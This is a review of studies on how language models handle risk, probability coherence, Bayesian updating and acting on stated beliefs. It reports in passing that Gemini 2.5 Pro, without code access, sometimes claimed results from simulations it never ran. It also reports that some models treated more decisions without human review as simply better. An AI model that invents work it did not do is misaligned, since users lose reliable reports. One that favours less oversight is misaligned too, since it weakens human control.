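Calculating an expected payoff is useful only if the payoff measures what matters. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a fund with a known return and one that might do much better or worse. Claude Opus 5 often chose the known return even when the other fund's average return was higher. It argued that a shortfall would seriously harm retired teachers, while a surplus would bring them only modest benefits, which is a standard argument from diminishing utility. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in this scenario.

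The models were less careful in a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review. One option fixed the number, and the other offered an even chance of 80 or 10 decisions in every 100. In the published examples, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the average of the gamble, 45, and chose the option with the higher number, as if more unreviewed decisions were always better. Claude Opus 5 questioned that assumption. The written explanations may not reflect how the models reached their choices, but the choices show the danger of treating any number in a prompt as a utility.

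### Asking models about themselves

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with both choice problems and questionnaires. On the questionnaires, models rate how much they enjoy thinking, how they control their emotions and how they usually make decisions. Questionnaires take less work to run than thousands of gambles, but a model can raise its score on them by describing itself as a careful thinker, whether or not it chooses carefully.

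Models' descriptions of themselves are poor guides to their behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which assigning a personality to a model changed its answers to a questionnaire on self-control but not its risk-taking in a card game. Other experiments found a weak link between questionnaire answers and behaviour within a session, and none across separate sessions. Similarly, people's answers to different risk questionnaires agree with one another but only weakly predict their behaviour in risky tasks, and their behaviour in one task is a poor guide to their behaviour in another. A company choosing a model for risky decisions should therefore test it on decisions like the ones it will face.

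### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on how much a model can calculate before it answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, allowed 12 models almost no calculation. Each had to choose between investments by producing a single piece of text, such as the letter A. The question gave each investment's average return and how much that return varied. All 12 models were averse to risk. They ranked the investments consistently and avoided any that were plainly worse. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that nobody should want, could change how strongly they favoured an option. These shifts mostly affected choices between options that the model valued almost equally.

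Bini and colleagues found that preferences become more human-like as models improve, but most models of 2026 have moved towards risk neutrality instead. Claude Opus 5 is an exception. Training probably explains these differences between models better than size does, though no study has isolated the cause.

When a question states the odds and payoffs and the model can work through them before answering, recent reasoning models usually identify and choose the option with the higher expected payoff, however the question is worded. This narrow conclusion is the best supported, with evidence from different research groups and different gambles. The numbers in those gambles also vary so widely that the models are unlikely to be repeating answers from their training data.

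The evidence doesn't support assigning a model a single attitude to risk, because its apparent attitude changes with the stakes, who benefits, and whether it chooses a gamble or sets a price for one. It also doesn't settle how the newest models treat rare events. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances, while the human tendency to overvalue lottery tickets and insurance appears at small probabilities. These experiments also rarely tell a model what its user values, so a high score shows that it can maximise a stated number but not that it would choose well for a particular person.

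## Audits of the probabilities language models state

Experimenters who give models gambles usually supply the probabilities. When someone asks an assistant whether a new shop will survive its first year, the model must estimate the probability itself, and nobody can score the estimate until the year is over. Researchers can audit coherence immediately, by asking the model about logically related events, such as the shop surviving and the shop closing, and checking whether its answers are consistent.

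### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, built such an audit on de Finetti's theorem. They treat each stated probability as the price of a $1 ticket and calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee:

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and maximizing it over the bets gives the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. The limit on b is needed because doubling every bet would double the profit.

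In one of their examples, a model gave probabilities for a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations:

| Event | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | buy 1/3 of a ticket |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | buy 1/3 of a ticket |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | sell 1/3 of a ticket |

The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, so the third should be 0.7833 too. The bettor pays 0.7833 / 3 = 0.2611 and receives 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722, and keeps the difference of 0.0111 whatever the return is. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects 1/3 on one ticket and pays out 1/3 on another. Otherwise no ticket pays.

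The profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 would make them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date between August and December 2025. They gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate session.

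All 15 models were incoherent, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding can't explain even the lowest figure, because answers with four decimals allow a profit of at most 0.00005.

The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. One reason is that daily returns are almost unpredictable. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the shape of the curve would score about 0.205. Another reason is that an error of 0.1 in a probability adds only 0.01 to the expected score. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

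Questions that link events made the answers less coherent. When GPT-OSS-120B also had to judge where two stocks would both end up, the measured profit rose by 0.0024 on average. Adding events can only raise this profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size and found that the profit was higher when the probabilities in a set had to add up exactly.

### Small changes to the question

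Of the 365,100 answers in the study, about 95% came from GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the models. Andrews and Sarkar used it to test how the wording of a question affects coherence:

| Change to the question | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| List how often past returns fell in each range | fell |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | fell |
| Ask about all 14 events together | fell almost to zero |
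| Name the company | rose slightly |
| Add a news headline about the company | rose a lot |
| Tell the model to count past returns, then use its judgment | rose a lot |

A headline made the forecasts less consistent with one another, though it may improve each forecast individually. Most irrelevant remarks also made the forecasts less consistent, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Inconsistency rose the most, up to about tenfold, when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

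A number in the prompt can make a model's stated probabilities incoherent by shifting them all towards that number. Suppose the number is 0.7 and each answer moves a tenth of the way towards it. An event's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.43 and its complement's rises from 0.60 to 0.61, so the two add up to 1.04 instead of 1. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time.

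### One conversation or several

Other models also become more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about future events in politics, technology and entertainment. They tested whether the models gave two descriptions of the same event the same probability, whether the probabilities of exclusive possibilities added up to 1, and whether the models rated a broader event at least as likely as a narrower one. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%.

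In separate sessions, most models failed each test in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. These figures count how often a guaranteed profit existed, not how large it was. They suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep the same beliefs from one session to the next.

Training may be partly responsible. A language model first learns to predict text by many authors who disagree, and Dragonevskiy (2026) proved in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that perfect prediction of such text can be incoherent. Suppose half of all authors say a treatment works and half say it doesn't. Among those who say it works, 80% write formally, compared with 20% of the others. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "it works" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2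 after a casual one. If the model traded at those probabilities, a bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the treatment works for 20 cents and sell it back for 80 cents.

An author's style helps predict what the author will write next, but a user's style is no evidence about the treatment. More data or a larger model wouldn't stop style from affecting the answer, though developers can add training that rewards giving the same answer in both styles. The proof doesn't show how much of the incoherence in today's assistants comes from this problem.

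### A statement and its negation

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, which software can use directly, for example to decide whether to flag a claim. They gave Jev 160 short texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels, and asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as random variation between repeated answers would explain.

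Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model run without extended reasoning, missed by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers instead calculated how likely its next word was to be "yes" or "no". By the second measure, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. So part of the incoherence depends on how researchers extract a probability.

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that a model's word probabilities are beliefs. A model spreads its probability over everything that could come next. The probabilities of "it will rain" and "it will not rain" therefore add up to less than 1 whenever any other continuation is possible, while coherent beliefs in the two would add up to exactly 1. This argument doesn't apply to a number the model writes in answer to a question.

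A model can pass the test for negation and still be incoherent elsewhere. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, because it slightly overestimated the probability of each label. People make a similar error when they judge three or more possibilities separately. Asking all the questions at once made GPT-OSS-120B's answers more coherent, but not Jev's. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly 1.

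### Revising a probability

Coherence also governs how a probability should change when evidence arrives, and the direction of the change is the easiest part to test. If the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby should lower the probability of rain. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday cases like this. For every configuration, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points.

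Jhang also replaced "here is something else you learned" with "someone said that". In 13 configurations, the probabilities then moved less, which is a sensible response to hearsay. But in seven configurations, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they also moved in the wrong direction more often, which would make sense only if someone saying a thing were evidence that it was false. The cases have no agreed numerical answers, so the experiment can't show whether the probabilities moved too much or too little.

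Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did measure the size of the change. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the dropout example, failing every course is six times as common among students who drop out as among those who don't, so it raises the odds of dropping out from 5:95 to 30:95, a probability of 0.24.

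The researchers compared the logarithm of the change in each model's odds with the logarithm of the correct change. Perfect updating gives a slope of 1. Every model had a slope below 1, and the best ones they list reached only 0.48. With that slope, the odds in the dropout example would rise by a factor of 2.4 instead of six, and the probability would reach only 0.11. Larger models came closer to Bayes' rule, but none of the models had more than about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and none had been trained for dialogue. The researchers couldn't explain the weak updating but suspected that their choice of evidence contributed to it.

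New evidence can make a model's predictions worse. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. All except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis less accurately the second time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out a calculation.

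### Reasoning and a calculator

Filbry and colleagues tested how much such a calculation helps. They invented eight classes of protein and six laboratory experiments, and gave each model all the probabilities needed to work out which class a protein belonged to. Each model chose an experiment, received the result and stated its new probabilities.

Without reasoning, all five models soon departed from Bayes' rule. They ended up giving the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did. Three of the models could also reason at length, and when they did, they calculated almost exactly the right probabilities. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal reasoner.

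In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer, so a computer has to estimate it by simulating many cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and its answers matched the ideal reasoner's. A user who needs a probability from several pieces of numerical evidence should therefore let the model reason and run code, and check that the code was run.

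*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates in games agree less with Bayes' rule as the interaction gets longer. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict in simulated trials as evidence accumulated. They departed from Bayes' rule even when told to follow it.

### Ignoring base rates

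People often ignore how common something is before the evidence arrives, an error called base-rate neglect. In the dropout example, someone who compares only the failure rates, 60% and 10%, gets 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86 instead of 0.24.

Older language models make this error too. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found severe base-rate neglect in Llama-3.1-70B's judgments of poker hands. The model also underused the information in its opponent's actions.

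Other models use base rates well, at least when the question supplies them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models used base rates accurately in their own judgments about people's professions, but then called a person who reasoned the same way in an equivalent case incompetent and immoral. The reasoning models in Filbry and colleagues' protein task also handled the starting probabilities correctly. None of these experiments tests whether the newest models look for a base rate that the user hasn't mentioned, and users usually don't mention one when they ask about a symptom or a business plan.

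### What incoherence costs

Nobody is betting against an assistant's answers, so incoherence harms a user only if it leads to a worse decision. Suppose the university from the dropout example uses a model's probabilities and offers support when the probability of dropping out is above 0.091. If the model gives 0.10 for dropping out but 0.92 for staying, which implies 0.08 for dropping out, the decision depends on which question the university asked. If the true probability is 0.08, offering support has an expected cost of 92 and waiting has an expected cost of 80, so the wrong choice adds only 12. A small inconsistency can change only close decisions, where both options are almost equally good.

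Larger inconsistencies are expensive. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.45 that a student will drop out and 0.95 that the same student will stay. These answers allow a guaranteed profit of 0.2, about the average for Mistral Small 3.2. A university that asked about staying will wait, and if 0.45 is the correct probability of dropping out, its expected cost will be 450 instead of 55.

Making answers coherent can also make them more accurate. Dragonevskiy extends a known proof that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score whichever outcome occurs. For the pair 0.45 and 0.95, the nearest coherent pair is 0.25 and 0.75, which improves the average score by 0.04. For the three stock-market probabilities, the improvement is only about 0.0001. The new probabilities can still be wrong. If 0.45 was correct, for example, 0.25 is far off.

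Forcing a model to follow Bayes' rule is riskier, because the result is only as accurate as the probabilities that go into it. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models often did better on tasks with their own rough updates than with exact calculation from their stated beliefs. The researchers conclude that those beliefs describe the world inaccurately. In Pal and colleagues' diabetes test, by contrast, exact calculation beat the model's direct answer for six of the seven models. Exact updating is clearly better when the inputs are right, as in the protein task.

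A model can also state probabilities that are perfectly coherent but useless. One that gave every label in Li and colleagues' test a probability of 1/3, and every negation 2/3, would pass all their checks without using the text. Extreme confidence can make a model look coherent too, whether or not its answers are right. Dragonevskiy found that a model with 7 billion parameters had almost no measurable incoherence on many questions because it answered with near certainty.

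## Tests of whether models act on the probabilities they state

An assistant that makes a decision itself may not use the probability it stated. It could estimate a patient's chance of heart disease at 20% and then choose as though it were 50%. The stated probability would then neither explain the assistant's choice nor help anyone predict its next one.

### Separate sessions for the probability and the decision

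To test whether a model acts on the probabilities it states, researchers give it the same evidence in two separate sessions and ask for a probability in one and a decision in the other. The answers are easy to compare if the researchers also tell the model how bad each error is, because the threshold rule then gives the right action for any stated probability. But usually nobody knows how bad the model considers each error. Suppose it gives a patient a 0.2 probability of having a disease in one session and diagnoses the disease in the other. It may be ignoring its own estimate, or it may regard a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 or lower.

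Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, derived two tests that work whatever the costs are.

The sufficiency test checks whether a model's action reveals anything about the outcome beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 chance of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in 60. The disease turns out to be present in 18 of the 40 (45%) and 12 of the 60 (20%). The stated probability is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill, but the model's choices used information that the probability left out.

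The test doesn't require knowing the model's utilities, because an option's expected utility depends only on those utilities and the probability. If all 100 patients have the same probability of being ill, each option has the same expected utility for all of them. Any difference in how the model treats them should then be random and unrelated to who is ill. This assumes that an error is equally bad for every patient.

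The monotonicity test checks whether choices shift steadily as the stated probability rises. With only two actions, one of them should become more common. With three, the middle one may become more common and then less common, as in this invented example:

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
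| High | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.83 |

An action's score is how much more valuable the action is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Here it is 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing. A model passes if any set of scores makes the average rise whenever the choices change, so the researchers used a computer to search for one. This makes the test so lenient that even a doctor who preferred to diagnose healthy patients and send sick ones home would pass.

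Yamin and colleagues proved that anyone who reports their beliefs truthfully and roughly maximises expected utility, with some randomness, passes both tests, and that any choices that pass could have come from such a person. But passing doesn't prove that the report is truthful. A model that always stated half the probability it acted on would pass both tests, because its choices would look like those of an honest model with different utilities.

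### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each setting had 200 cases, and the models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort.

Every model failed the sufficiency test in every setting, but most failures were small. The researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the average squared error by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both settings of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama. In the example with 100 patients, the reduction would be about 7%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't make the models pass.

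On the monotonicity test, choices clearly shifted steadily in one direction in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and setting. The shift was too weak to confirm in 6 others, and no set of scores fitted in the remaining one, Llama on fever.

An honest model can fail the sufficiency test if its judgment varies between sessions. If it works out each case afresh, the probability behind its decision may differ from the one it stated, in which case the decision carries extra information about who is ill. A model that always defers passes too easily, because its action never changes and so gives no information about who is ill.

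Yamin and colleagues also tested whether each model's probabilities were coherent with one another. They checked whether its probability of illness equalled the average of its probabilities after each possible further finding, weighted by how likely it thought each finding was. Models that did well on the two decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

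In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for variation between sessions by treating each answer as an imperfect sign of one underlying belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average response.

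Three of the questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a range. The other 13 asked for decisions. One of these left the costs open, and the other 12 presented four thresholds in three wordings each. For a threshold of 20%, the wordings for kidney disease were:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.
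- Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Someone who maximises expected points or minimises expected cost should give the same answer to all three.

Smolin and Wilder then assigned each case a single number between 0 and 1 and fitted a curve for each decision, with "yes" becoming more likely as the number rose. On new cases, they inferred the number from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred the number from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

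They measured success by concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly ordered two cases in which a model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and much lower for weaker ones, such as Gemma 3 4B. Giving each case two numbers instead of one hardly improved the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

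A model can have high concordance without following instructions. If it screened only when the probability reached 40%, despite being told to screen at 20%, its decisions would still be perfectly predictable. Smolin and Wilder therefore also estimated the threshold each model used. The strongest model they examined came close to the instructed thresholds in all three wordings. Weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent wordings, and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. Risk aversion could explain some of this, since the bets mention gains and losses.

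### Bets against stated beliefs

An earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), found much less agreement. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model $100, set the price of the bet at the site's probability, and told the model to bet in line with its beliefs.

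Which side a model should bet on depends on how its probability compares with the market price. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the market price implies 0.8, the model should bet against it, because a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 80 cents but is worth only 60 cents by the model's own estimate. No model chose the side favoured by its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and several strong models, including the GPT models, chose the wrong side more than half the time.

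The models' ability to calculate bets doesn't fully explain this. In a warm-up with a fair coin and a wrong price, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount. However, the warm-up couldn't detect models that back the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. The market price is also evidence that a sensible forecaster would take into account. Doing so should normally move the forecaster's probability towards the price but not past it, which can justify a smaller bet but not a bet on the other side.

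Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that would reliably supply correct answers, and told them to use it only when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was lower, but for some, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. Across the experiments, better calibrated models were hardly more consistent (the average correlation was 0.17).

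Smolin and Wilder probably reached a different result partly because their most capable models were much newer. The standards also differ. Smolin and Wilder fit a separate threshold to each question, so in their main test a model that is always too cautious with bets still counts as predictable. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the one that the model's stated probability calls for.

### When wrong answers are expensive

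Models can also fail to act on their confidence when they decide whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a stated number of points (λ) and declining to answer scored zero. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

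The models kept answering almost every question, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. On a very hard exam, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was only 0.51, yet with penalties of 10 or more, just 19% of its decisions about whether to answer were the best ones given its stated confidence. If it had always made the best decision by that standard, its score, scaled by the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.69 to about zero. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

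Other experiments found that models do respond to confidence and risk. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low, and confidence predicted abstention far better than other features of the questions. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) asked models to sort sentences into two categories and sometimes warned that one answer was risky. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium all adjusted their choices when warned.

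The prompts may explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Models may follow plain advice to be cautious but fail to work out how cautious a numerical penalty should make them.

### Paid contracts and models' estimates of their own ability

In many decisions, a model is uncertain whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine contracts, one after another, to write short programs. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, so a model maximizing expected profit should accept a contract whenever its chance of success was above 0.5. The models could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that judged its own ability perfectly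 would average 50 cents per contract offered.

The decisions roughly fitted the models' estimates. At each level of earnings so far, a single threshold on the estimated chance of success separated nearly all the accepted contracts from the declined ones. But the models wrote the estimate and then the decision in the same reply, so they could have made the two match. A model that accepts almost every contract also fits a low threshold, even if it ignores its estimates.

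Every model kept overestimating its success rate, even after seeing its own failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although it became no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

Barkan and colleagues found the same overconfidence on a larger set of 1,140 programming tasks. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude models seemed to be improving. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in these two experiments because a model could otherwise solve the task before estimating its chances.

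In a third experiment, ten models worked through longer software repairs and gave a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Such overconfidence matters for an agent that must decide when to give up or ask for help. However, the newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

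A model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones also depends on the task, because a harder task gives it less information to judge by. Servajean and Servajean therefore compared each model's confidence ratings with those of an ideal judge that had the same information. They expressed the result as a ratio, where 1 means the model's ratings were as good as the ideal judge's. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium scored between 0.5 and 1 in all three sorting tasks, so their confidence ratings were informative but could have been better.

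### Recovering a model's utilities from its choices

If we know a model's probabilities and its choices, we can work out which utilities would make those choices rational. In the contract experiment, a model at its threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining. Suppose its threshold is 0.7 when it has earned nothing so far. Then

0.7 × u(1) + 0.3 × u(−1) = u(0).

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −2.33, so losing a dollar lowers this model's utility 2.33 times as much as winning one raises it. Repeating the calculation at other levels of earnings gives the rest of the utility function. All the models were risk-averse when measured this way.

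A high threshold could also reflect a model's distrust of its own estimates. After failing, a model may treat its estimate of 0.7 as 0.5, and so be indifferent between accepting and declining a contract. Many of the models accepted far fewer contracts after failures but lowered their stated chance of success only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but distrust of the estimates could produce the same choices.

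In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues inferred the costs behind models' decisions in the same four medical settings. They assumed that a model usually picks the action with the lowest expected cost but sometimes picks another, more often when the expected costs are close. They then searched for the costs of a false alarm, a miss and a deferral that made the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between these costs are meaningful, because the scale is arbitrary.

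Suppose a model switches from ruling a disease out to diagnosing it at a stated probability of 0.2. This implies that it treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, so at 0.2 either choice has an expected loss of 0.8 false alarms. If the model defers at that point instead, it must treat deferring as less bad than 0.8 false alarms. These figures assume that the model acts on the probabilities it states. If it always states half the probability it acts on, it really switches at 0.4 and treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the probabilities barely changed their estimates, but a consistent distortion like this one could change them a lot.

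The researchers also asked the models to describe their own costs, and checked how often each set of costs predicted the actual decision:

| Model | Costs the model described | Costs recovered from choices | Recovered costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
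| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models described their priorities poorly and often overstated how much worse they considered a miss than a false alarm. The recovered costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which makes their decisions easy to predict.

When Yamin and colleagues told a model which penalties to use, its choices usually shifted in the right direction, though often by too little or too much, and sometimes they shifted in the wrong direction. Putting the true probability in the prompt also changed the penalties inferred from the models' choices, and the models behaved as though deferring carried a larger penalty. A hospital that gives an assistant a better risk estimate may therefore unintentionally change how the assistant weighs errors.

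Researchers can use the same method to infer the priorities of a deployed assistant, such as one that advises people how urgently to seek care. In the study that the dropout example comes from, Yamin and colleagues also train small models to act on the probabilities they state.

### Do models have beliefs?

Some philosophers hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has the belief and is rational. By that standard, Smolin and Wilder's results support the idea that capable models have beliefs. But Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that these models have beliefs.

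A sceptic could suggest that a model only registers how alarming a patient's record sounds. All its answers would then rise and fall together, and a single number would predict them without being a probability. This explanation fits the weaker models quite well. It fits the strongest models less well, because they switched decisions close to the thresholds they were given, and a sense of alarm doesn't indicate where 5% or 33% lies. Smolin and Wilder could also predict the strongest models' choices in a domain and a wording they hadn't used to fit the curves.

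Changing a belief directly and observing the behaviour would be better evidence than prediction. Kumaran and colleagues attempted this in Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference in the model's internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added that difference to its activity on new questions. The model abstained less when they shifted its activity towards high confidence and more when they shifted it towards low confidence. However, they defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the change may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself.

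A model doesn't necessarily act on the information it has. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway. They also estimated where the model "believed" it was from its internal activity, and which positions it valued from its moves. By this measure, the value it lost by not choosing the best move for its own belief fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when it reasoned first. The estimate of its position became less precise, though, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from knowing its position better. The measure is rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

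Even if models have beliefs, those beliefs may differ from one session to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers also predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning. A user who wants the probability behind a recommendation is therefore better off asking in the same conversation, because a new one may produce a different estimate.

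## Tasks where a model must explore or ask before deciding

When a prompt states the odds of a gamble or contains a patient's record, a model only has to draw a conclusion. But many real requests leave out something important, so the model has to search, run a test or ask a question before it acts. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) compares such steps to turning a puzzle cube around, which leaves the puzzle unchanged but lets the player see another side before choosing a move.

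### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much learning something before choosing improves the expected result. Of 1,000 students at the university with the dropout problem, 50 will drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. If the university knows nothing more about each student, it should wait, at a total cost of 50 × 1,000 = 50,000.

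Suppose a questionnaire flags 60% of the students who will drop out and 10% of the rest. It then flags 30 future dropouts and 95 others. If the university supports only these students, it spends 9,500 on students who would have stayed and misses 20 dropouts, which costs 20,000. The total cost falls to 29,500, a saving of 20.50 per student. The questionnaire is therefore worth giving if it costs 10 per student, but not if it costs 30.

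In a group where half the students will drop out, the same questionnaire is worthless because the university should support every student whatever the answers. The probability of dropping out rises from 50% to 86% for a student the questionnaire flags and falls to 31% for one it doesn't, but both are far above the 9.1% threshold for offering support.

### Exploring and exploiting

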